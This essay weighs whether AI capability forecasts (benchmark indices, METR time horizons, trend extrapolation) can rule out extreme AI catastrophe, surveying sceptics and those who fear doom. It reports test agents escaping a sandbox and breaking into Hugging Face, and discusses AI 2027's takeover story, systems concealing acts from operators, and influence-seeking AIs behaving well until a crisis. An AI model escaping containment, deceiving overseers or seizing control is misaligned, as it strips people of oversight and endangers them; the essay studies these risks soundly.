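# Can forecasts of AI capability rule out catastrophe?

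## What is being forecast, and what ruling out means

Capability forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. In a method called trend extrapolation, researchers test each new system, plot its result against its release date, fit a curve to the points and extend the curve to predict future results. People now cite such forecasts in debates about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Some think that researchers measure progress well enough to rule out, at least for some years, scenarios in which AI kills most people or takes control from them. Others reject this for different reasons. Some hold that a trend gives no warning of an abrupt jump, some that the same trends lead to dangerous systems within years, and some that no estimate in this area is reliable enough to support either conclusion.

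The neutral term for the outcomes at issue is *extreme scenario*, meaning one in which AI causes human extinction, the death of a large share of humanity, or permanent loss of human control. The common terms are partisan. People who doubt the danger call it "speculative doomsday", and "doomer", for a person who fears it, is now common in the press, as in Tom's Guide's *I had ChatGPT explain the 7 main arguments AI doomers make*. The word "speculative" does reflect a real objection. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. But many insiders do not regard the danger as idle speculation. The economist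 Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

### From capability to catastrophe

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the popular label for figures like Hubinger's. Harford compares it with the standard that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, developed for predictions of any kind, which is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Waiting is a poor way to check a prediction that all humans will die, because nobody would be left to confirm it. A capability forecast can meet the standard because someone can run the test on the deadline.

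A figure for P(doom) also combines several forecasts. The first is about capability, meaning what systems will be able to do by a given date. The second is about conduct, meaning whether anyone will run such a system with enough access to do harm, and whether the system or its user will then act dangerously. The third is about the outcome, since people might contain the harm long before it reached the scale of an extreme scenario. Test results are direct evidence about capability, but they tell us only a little about conduct and almost nothing about the outcome.

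*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and review, traces much confusion to a similar blurring. It distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

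The delay is less reassuring for extreme scenarios than for jobs. Sarma and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability can matter before wide deployment. It can matter even if the system is not on sale. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later published an investigation of the agents' behaviour.

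### The measurements

The crudest measure is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is an input rather than an ability. Sarma and colleagues accept it only as a supplementary guide for policy because, although outsiders can observe it more easily than ability, the same amount of computation can produce models of different ability, and developers often keep the figures private.

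A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks are fixed, a benchmark can only distinguish between models within a certain range of ability. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. When strong models all score near full marks, the benchmark is "saturated". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Measuring a trend over a decade therefore requires a scale that still works after individual benchmarks have saturated.

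A *capability index* is one such scale: a single score per model, which statisticians estimate from many benchmarks. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from some 40 benchmarks. The method depends on overlap. Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and models B and C a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show how much harder the second test is, and with that correction A and C can go on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

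$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real table of scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 25% on the steeper ARC-AGI; a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

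Only differences between models are meaningful on this scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two, so no particular index value marks the onset of danger. *General capability*, an essay on the units of AI progress, goes further and compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. This matters a good deal for ruling things out, because a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low index score.

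The *time horizon* has a more natural unit, human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark now available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

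1. Skilled professionals attempted a set of 170 tasks, which ran from one-second choices between files to software projects of about 30 hours. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length.
2. Each AI model attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers recorded success or failure.
3. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve, which gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of task length.
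4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The chance that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* is $\sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$, where β is the steepness of that model's curve. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logs is zero, so the chance is one half.

A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. The fitted curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the model roughly a 20% chance of success on four-hour tasks. Someone who needs only one success might try again, but repetition does not always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another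 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work alone, or its ability to do work in general. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions clear enough for a computer to score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the research tasks that AI can complete in practice. If he is right, and if dangerous work resembles the work he looked at, forecasts from those horizons err on the cautious side for ruling out a scenario. METR has also called values above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's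 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement.

On any of these scales, a *discontinuity* is a jump to well above the earlier trend. Forecasters often express its size in years of progress at the old rate. If an index has risen ten points a year and a new model scores thirty points above the trend line, the discontinuity is three years.

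### The exclusion chain

*Ruling out* a scenario means showing that its probability over a stated period is below a stated level. The claim can't be checked unless it gives both. Harford reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If we take those figures at face value and set the level at 1%, we can rule out the event up to 2030 but not up to 2050.

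The argument from capability forecasts to such a conclusion is short. Let S be an extreme scenario, C a capability and T a date.

1. S cannot happen unless some AI system has C.
2. The probability that any system has C before T is at most *p*.
3. So the probability that S happens before T is at most *p*.

The probability of S is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of S given C. Since the second factor cannot exceed one, S can be no more probable than C. The argument is attractive because it needs no estimate of conduct or outcome. It assumes the worst about both, treating catastrophe as certain if C arrives, so even a person with no idea whether an advanced system would turn on its makers can accept the conclusion. If C is likely before T, however, the bound is too loose to rule out S, even though S may still be improbable.

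The claim that S requires C is the step that trend data support least. It has to hold for every route to S. Human accomplices might supply what a system lacks, many copies of a weaker system might together do what one could not, or a narrow specialist system might bring about S despite scoring low on everything else. If *q* is the probability that S happens before T without C, the bound is *p* + *q*. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 3%, the bound is 4%. Better trend data that reduced *p* to 0.1% would lower the bound only to 3.1%.

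This link also requires somebody to turn C into a number on a scale, because C usually starts as a description, such as the ability to deceive operators for months while preparing an attack. Ho and colleagues checked their index against METR's time horizons and found a close fit, with the index accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Nobody can run the same check against extreme scenarios, because none has occurred.

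The forecast that C will not exist before T assumes that the measure tracks C and that *p* allows enough for a change of pace. It also covers *any* system, including those a developer has built but not released. METR publishes horizons for public models and warns readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable ones. Including unreleased models can materially change an estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a greater acceleration in Anthropic's progress than the 1.7-fold figure in one of Anthropic's own model documents, because METR had included data from unreleased models.

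The change of pace that worries forecasters most is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs. If the effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. A forecast that leaves this possibility out of *p* assumes that it won't happen, although that is one of the main points in dispute.

Any error in the earlier steps carries over to the conclusion, so *p* must also include the chance that the forecasting method is wrong, which limits how small *p* can justifiably be. The conclusion also covers only events before T. If the bound ends in 2030, a system built in 2029 that does its damage in 2031 is not a counterexample.

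### How much an exclusion covers

The most modest form of ruling out covers one model over some months. A developer tests the model and argues that it cannot do a certain dangerous thing, or is very unlikely to. The developer does not need to extrapolate, because the model already exists and can be examined, but the argument can still fail. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

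A much stronger claim covers all systems until a given date. It includes models that nobody has built yet, from every developer in the world, so no test of an existing model can establish it alone. The exclusion chain is meant to support this claim, and most of the dispute is about whether it does so well enough. People sometimes move from the modest claim to this one without noticing, when they observe that today's chatbots could not do such a thing and conclude that the next few years are safe.

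A rising trend can show that C is still some way off, but not that it will never arrive. Suppose C lies a thousand times beyond the present time horizon, or about ten doublings away. Those doublings would take just under six years at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and forty months at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives. Ruling out an extreme scenario permanently requires an argument that doesn't rest on the trend, such as a ceiling on what AI can ever do, or safeguards that will hold against every system anyone goes on to build.

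## The case that trend data constrain the forecast

AI has improved at a fairly steady pace on the scales researchers use, although developers release models at irregular intervals and often change their methods. People who doubt extreme scenarios infer that if today's systems are far from being able to overpower humanity, a system that can is unlikely to appear next month, and anyone who predicts one has to explain why the pace should change. They also conclude that a steady pace gives people time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour in weaker systems.

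### Why progress might stay smooth

The economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known explanation of why progress should be regular. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI will cause human extinction, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a single AI system improving itself so quickly that it goes from modest ability to power over the world in days or weeks. Hanson replied that innovation mostly comes in small pieces. He thinks useful ability depends less on a few deep insights about minds than on a huge stock of specific knowledge and tools, which thousands of firms build and trade. By his reasoning, a project that improved itself in isolation would have to out-innovate the rest of the economy combined.

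Simple statistics support him up to a point. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements, each of which varies by about its own average size. The total then typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its size, which is 10% for a hundred improvements and 1% for ten thousand. The curve stays smooth even though nobody can predict any single improvement. The calculation fails if one improvement is far larger than the rest, or if the improvements are not independent. Recursive self-improvement would make them dependent, because each advance would speed up the next.

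Hanson argues only against a sudden takeover by one system. Many small innovations can still transform the world very quickly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy of computer-emulated human brains that doubles in size every month or so, with ordinary humans living in retirement at its edges.

### The missing jump

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that people who fear extinction believe systems like ChatGPT and Claude are close to a sharp transition from their current path to runaway *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. The essay finds nothing in a realistic understanding of the technology to support this belief. A forecaster who extrapolates from current trends would agree, because the transition would be a large break from those trends. But an extreme scenario does not require a sharp transition.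 The essay grants that someone could use AI to design a deadly and highly contagious virus, though it expresses hope that AI would help others develop vaccines quickly.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, complain more generally about a lack of evidence. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they consider the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom. They say they expected evidence and found vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. This is a fair reason to doubt the near-certainty in the book's title, but it does not establish that the probability of catastrophe is low. Nobody can have direct evidence about how systems more capable than any that exist will behave, so someone who accepted only direct evidence would have to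 reject every warning about such systems, including a correct one.

Erdil also gives a positive reason to expect a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He doubts that automated researchers could set off an intelligence explosion by writing better software, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If he is right, we can exclude takeover by a broadly superhuman AI for some years, but not for the second half of the century.

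The forecast depends heavily on which trend one extends. Test scores suggest that AI will match skilled people at long tasks within years, whereas the share of paid work that AI has taken over suggests a much later date. Naam, the critic of METR's charts, trusts practical use more than tests. His September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, compares the two. The comparison is evidence about pace, and its importance depends on whether the gap between test results and practical use is constant. If measured time horizons are always ten times too long, the correction is about 3.3 doublings, which at a four-month doubling time delays any given capability by only thirteen months. If practical ability also grows more slowly than test results, the delay gets longer every year, and the case for ruling out catastrophe becomes much stronger.

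### What the sceptics exclude

The psychologist Steven Pinker is probably the most prominent sceptic. In September 2026 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate about the danger of AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but repeated that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of the letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously.

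A bad enough bioterrorist attack would be an extreme scenario, so Pinker is ruling out one cause of catastrophe more than catastrophe itself. He thinks it absurd that a machine would pursue domination, or a single goal regardless of the consequences, merely because it was intelligent. This belief comes from his theory of intelligence, and a graph of AI progress could not confirm or refute it.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks it very unlikely that AI will wipe out humanity. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he says he cannot categorically deny that it will happen, but puts the idea in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow. He gives no number or time period, so he does not rule it out in the strict sense.

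In a debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a podcast on AI, puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", even though he expects recursive self-improvement within a year. He argues that many AIs will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one of them from taking control of the future.

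Competition among AIs might stop one from dominating the others and still leave humans with very little power. A probability of exactly zero is also a problem, because no evidence can change it. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one, which many people would call extinction. So the only complete exclusion among these positions depends on a favourable definition, and it doesn't rely on a slow or steady trend.

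### Small failures first

A more practical argument for gradual progress is that small failures should come before large ones. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, an early one will do limited harm, its makers will investigate, and the next will be safer. Commercial aviation became safe in much this way. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a failure. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment without internet access, but by Mounk's account they escaped and coordinated to look for solutions to the problems in their test. Nobody died, and investigators could study what happened.

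The argument works only if people can correct a fault before much more capable systems arrive. Suppose investigating and repairing a fault takes a year. If time horizons double every seven months, the new systems will have time horizons about three times as long as those of the systems investigated. If they double every four months, the new time horizons will be eight times as long. A safeguard that would have worked on the old system may not work on its successor, so even if steady growth gives people a warning, it also limits how long that warning stays useful.

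It also assumes that a system capable of a large failure will first commit small ones where people can see them. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) recounts the more pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, in which this does not happen. A superintelligent AI waits until humans believe they have solved *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. It cures most diseases and ends poverty before it turns on them. Pinker does not find the story credible, but the point does not depend on its details. If a system has a reason to behave well while people are watching, a good record is weak evidence about what it will do later.

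### The same curves, a few years on

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to derive an extreme scenario by assuming that measured trends in AI progress will continue.

1. Computing power and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete go on growing, until in early 2027 a company has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply.
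2. Copies of this system take over much of the company's own AI research. Progress in methods becomes about five times as fast, and then much faster as the AI improves at the rest of the research.
3. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence.
4. Competition with China persuades the company and the American government to keep using it, despite evidence that its goals are not the intended ones.
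5. Once factories and robots have made it independent of people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, in mid-2030.

Only the first step extends a measured trend. The second and third depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and the last two are forecasts of conduct and outcome. A critic can therefore accept the trend and reject the later steps. But the first step is enough to defeat a careless argument for ruling out catastrophe, such as the claim that AI is safe because its horizon is only a few hours long. That horizon will lengthen as the trend continues.

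Pinker makes fun of the date, noting in late November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. At the time of publication, the authors had called 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for the capability to arrive, with medians somewhat later. The deaths they describe come in 2030. The mode and the median can differ a good deal in forecasts like this, because progress can't be much faster than the authors imagined but could be decades slower. The possibility of very late dates makes the median later without changing the mode.

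Alexander has since defended a simpler version of the argument in a public reply to Pinker. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that the same process will soon produce GPT-7, 8 and 9, and that at some point the series will exceed human intelligence. Pinker cites estimates by Alexander that range from one in five to one in three for the chance that AI exterminates humanity, so even at the top of that range Alexander thinks survival is twice as likely as extinction. Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). If that criticism is right, it also applies to any equally informal estimate low enough to rule out extinction.

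Pinker's deeper objection is that there is no single quantity to extrapolate. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A line from animals to dull humans to clever humans to superintelligence would then be meaningless. In reply, Alexander reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also cites a spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which purports to prove that machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. Current systems have surprising weaknesses, but he expects continued progress to lift even their worst abilities above the human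 level.

The statistics answer the claim that general ability is a meaningless notion, but they are less useful against the claim about experiment. A very clever system might still have to wait months for the result of a drug trial, and such delays would slow many plans, including malicious ones. However, Pinker's objection also makes it harder to use trends to rule out disaster, because the more ability is a collection of separate skills, the less reassurance a low index score can give about specialised systems.

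### Every exponential levels off

People who object to extrapolating a rising curve usually say that no process grows exponentially forever. Growth eventually slows, and the curve flattens into an S-shape, or *sigmoid*. An epidemic, for example, spreads quickly at first but slows once few uninfected people remain. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody wanted to pay for faster aircraft.

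Alexander answers this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that AI progress must level off, but asks why it should do so now, or just below a dangerous level. He gives examples of forecasters who wrongly expected a trend to flatten. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would steady. Energy forecasters predicted each year that growth in solar power would level off. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model released was well above the curve.

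These cases show that the mistake is common, but Alexander chose them for that purpose, and anyone could collect a similar list of trends that broke early, including his own airspeed example. The mathematics gives a better reason for caution. A standard sigmoid at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started out as. Unless the measurements are more precise than that, researchers cannot tell the two curves apart or estimate the ceiling. Growth must stop, but that alone does not rule out catastrophe without an argument that the ceiling is below the dangerous level.

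For people who admit that they do not understand the process well enough to find the ceiling, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's Law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend is *t* years old, the chance that it continues for at least another *x* years is

$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes *t* seven. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%, which matches his 22% chance of an earlier end. The chance that it lasts at least another seven is one half.

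The earlier example was a capability ten doublings beyond today's systems. The formula gives a 68% chance that the trend lasts the forty months needed at the faster doubling time, and a 55% chance that it lasts the almost six years needed at the slower one. For someone with no further knowledge, the capability is therefore more likely than not to arrive, and the trend gives no grounds for ruling out anything that requires the capability.

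But the rule is sensitive to the starting date. Alexander himself says the clock should start at the last change in the trend, and METR's doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about four. If that change happened two years ago, *t* is two, and the chance of another forty months at the new pace falls to 38%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be a further acceleration. Lindy's Law is useful mainly against confident claims that progress is about to stop, and it gives little support to confident claims that progress will continue.

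Alexander mainly argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some frightening level bears the burden of proof. They should either produce a model, with figures for things like data centre growth and algorithmic improvement, or explain why ignorance should lead us to expect progress to stop early. This is persuasive against a claim of *never*. A claim about the next year or two is easier to defend, because someone can accept that the trend will continue and argue only that AI won't become dangerous that soon.

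### A gradualist who expects danger

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of the argument for smooth progress and still expects serious danger. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. Many groups will be trying to profit from each improvement, so few large gains will be left for one project to make at once. He made the claim testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year.

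People call this a "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's version. Christiano pointed out that it makes AI matter *sooner*, since the weaker systems that come first must be strong enough to reshape the economy. The most popular evidence for a jump is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with brains only a few times larger. Christiano answered that evolution did not select for the ability to do science or build machines. Engineers are trying to produce useful AI, so they will probably pick up the intermediate gains that evolution missed.

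Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways a gradual transition could go wrong. People might hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as reported profit or approval, until nobody could steer society back towards what people really want. Or many systems that had learned to seek influence might behave well for years and then fail together in a crisis. Neither scenario involves a jump in capability, so if Christiano is right about them, ruling out discontinuities would not remove a large part of the risk.

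By November 2026 Christiano was more worried about the near future. Mother Jones quotes him, now a member of OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in the same weeks that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. The new evidence was mainly a METR report on how much AI had already sped up development at Anthropic. OpenAI's research found a much smaller effect, and Mother Jones describes Christiano's six-month timeline as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom give timelines in years.

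His warning also covers more than extinction, and "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%. Still, it shows why gradualism is less reassuring than it seems. World output has not doubled in four years and could not do so by May 2027. If an AI with broadly superhuman abilities caused a disaster by then, it would happen without the economic warning that Christiano predicted in 2018. Capability can rise smoothly inside a few companies while the economy, where most people would look for signs of it, hardly changes.

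### The dooms that did not arrive

Sceptics also have an argument that does not depend on measuring AI. People have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming as earlier predictions. According to the essay, the fear is only about a century old. The early Industrial Revolution produced nothing similar, and the nineteenth-century worry that coal would run out never spread far beyond intellectuals. But after the First World War, thinkers across the West suddenly began to warn that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. The essay suggests that a cultural habit generates such predictions whether or not they are true.

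It also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. Past failures can at most supply a starting probability, which depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* similar trials as $1/(n+2)$. With Palladium's four earlier dooms, the chance that the fifth comes true is one in six, which is not far below Alexander's lowest estimate. If the class is instead a thousand technologies that somebody once called dangerous, the chance is about one in a thousand. A chance below 1% requires at least 99 comparable cases, and a list that long has to include inventions that nobody seriously expected to kill everyone.

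It is also unclear how many of the four predictions have failed. A nuclear war could still happen, so that prediction has not been proved false. Some warnings also changed what people did. Palladium credits the fear of industrial war with helping to create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship construction. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it looks like a false alarm in a simple count. Some pessimists were also partly right, since they correctly expected cities to be bombed in the next war but greatly overestimated the effect.

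Humanity's survival so far may be weak evidence that past dangers were small, because nobody could have recorded its extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 article of that name. Suppose each of four past dangers had a probability *q* of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all four is $(1-q)^4$, which is 6% if *q* is one half and 96% if *q* is one in a hundred, so survival seems to be strong evidence that *q* is small. But anyone who estimates *q* must have survived, so on another view the chance of finding a clean record is 100% whatever *q* was, and we learn nothing from it. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right.

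The dispute hardly matters for most of the predicted catastrophes that never happened. Mass starvation, wars over resources or the collapse of society would have left many millions of people alive to describe them, so the absence of these disasters is ordinary evidence that they are less common than people feared. The same is true of AI scenarios that leave survivors, including those in which humans permanently lose control. The absence of past catastrophes might be worthless as evidence only about complete extinction.

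A larger problem is that the argument treats past and future dangers as samples from the same distribution. In every earlier case, people faced machines and weapons that could not plan or act on their own. If AI gains those abilities at the rate the curves suggest, the old cases become a worse guide each year. A sceptic who uses the steady growth of AI capability to rule out sudden jumps cannot also assume that the danger has stayed constant since 1918.

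## The case that trends cannot exclude sudden or new capabilities

A trend line summarises how some measure behaved under the methods engineers were using at the time. Yudkowsky and those who share his view think this is too little to exclude an extreme scenario. They have several reasons, which people on both sides tend to conflate, although a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. A steady improvement can have an abrupt effect once it passes a threshold. A new method can start a separate trend. The dangerous ability may be one that nobody tests. And someone may know how a process will end without knowing the steps or the date.

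None of them implies that danger is close. Sarma and colleagues point out that human-level AI could arrive soon and still improve gradually afterwards. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a takeoff fast if superintelligence follows human-level AI within minutes to days, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. That definition doesn't depend on when the takeoff begins, so it could be fast or slow whether it began in 2028 or 2060.

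### Thresholds

In September 2021 Yudkowsky posted a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, and the two then argued about it online. They disagreed mainly about whether small improvements must have small effects (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a nuclear chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor, *k*, is the ratio of the new generation's size to the old one's. After *n* generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of $k^n$. Over ten thousand generations, a *k* of 0.999 reduces the number about 22,000-fold, while a *k* of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. A builder who keeps adding uranium raises *k* smoothly, and for a long time very little happens. In general, smooth growth in an ability guarantees smooth growth in its effect only if the function relating them has no steep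 part.

Yudkowsky thinks a small gain in an AI's ability to conceal its actions could suddenly change how it behaves. He argues that an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its acts from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because they could catch it, while a slightly better system that can hide everything has no reason to wait. Suppose a takeover needs a hundred separate acts, all of which must escape notice. Raising each act's chance of escaping notice from 95% to 99.9% raises the whole plan's chance from 0.6% to 90%.

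Christiano again argued that slightly worse AIs would come first. If one AI can go from modest ability to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier someone would have had an AI that could do it in a month, and that AI would have reached superintelligence first. Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but denied that their effects are proportional to how close they come to the final version. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. He also argued that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

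Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats thresholds as the most compelling argument for a future jump in capability, but expects their impact to be small. Its example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This technique outperforms simpler ways of prompting only beyond a certain point, yet average performance with it improves smoothly as models grow. Large jumps are rare even though many technologies have thresholds, which is a reason to give a jump a low probability. The plan still advises caution, because no theory excludes one.

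The concealment story would lose support if weaker systems often attempted harm they could not hide. The break-in at Hugging Face counts somewhat against it, since the agents went ahead even though they could not keep the attack secret. Yudkowsky could answer that his story is about systems clever enough to have a larger plan and hold it back. A better theory would help us predict thresholds more than further incidents would, because a threshold surprises only people who track the wrong quantity. A physicist who can measure *k* and knows that its critical value is 1 can predict the chain reaction, but nobody knows the equivalent quantity for AI.

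### A new method

A forecast that extends a trend also assumes that engineers will keep using similar methods. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases his position on the chance that they won't. He thinks that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent, but he expects somebody to discover a different learning method that will. He notes that even existing designs follow different *scaling laws*, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computation. For example, the transformer, which today's language models use, has a different curve from an older design called the LSTM. After a larger change of method, he says, the present curves will be irrelevant.

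His evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across a hundred million similar units. The design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and people have used it, unchanged, to invent farming, science and rockets. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of how it works, but none has produced a simulation that can do what the cortex does.

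Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI of this kind. He also guesses that between zero and thirty person-years of research would take the method from its first impressive results to superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* puts the figure in the millions. The leap would not need recursive self-improvement, and the AI might seize power before its makers had put it to any use. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. The brain shows that an efficient method is possible, but not that people will find it soon or that their first version will work well.

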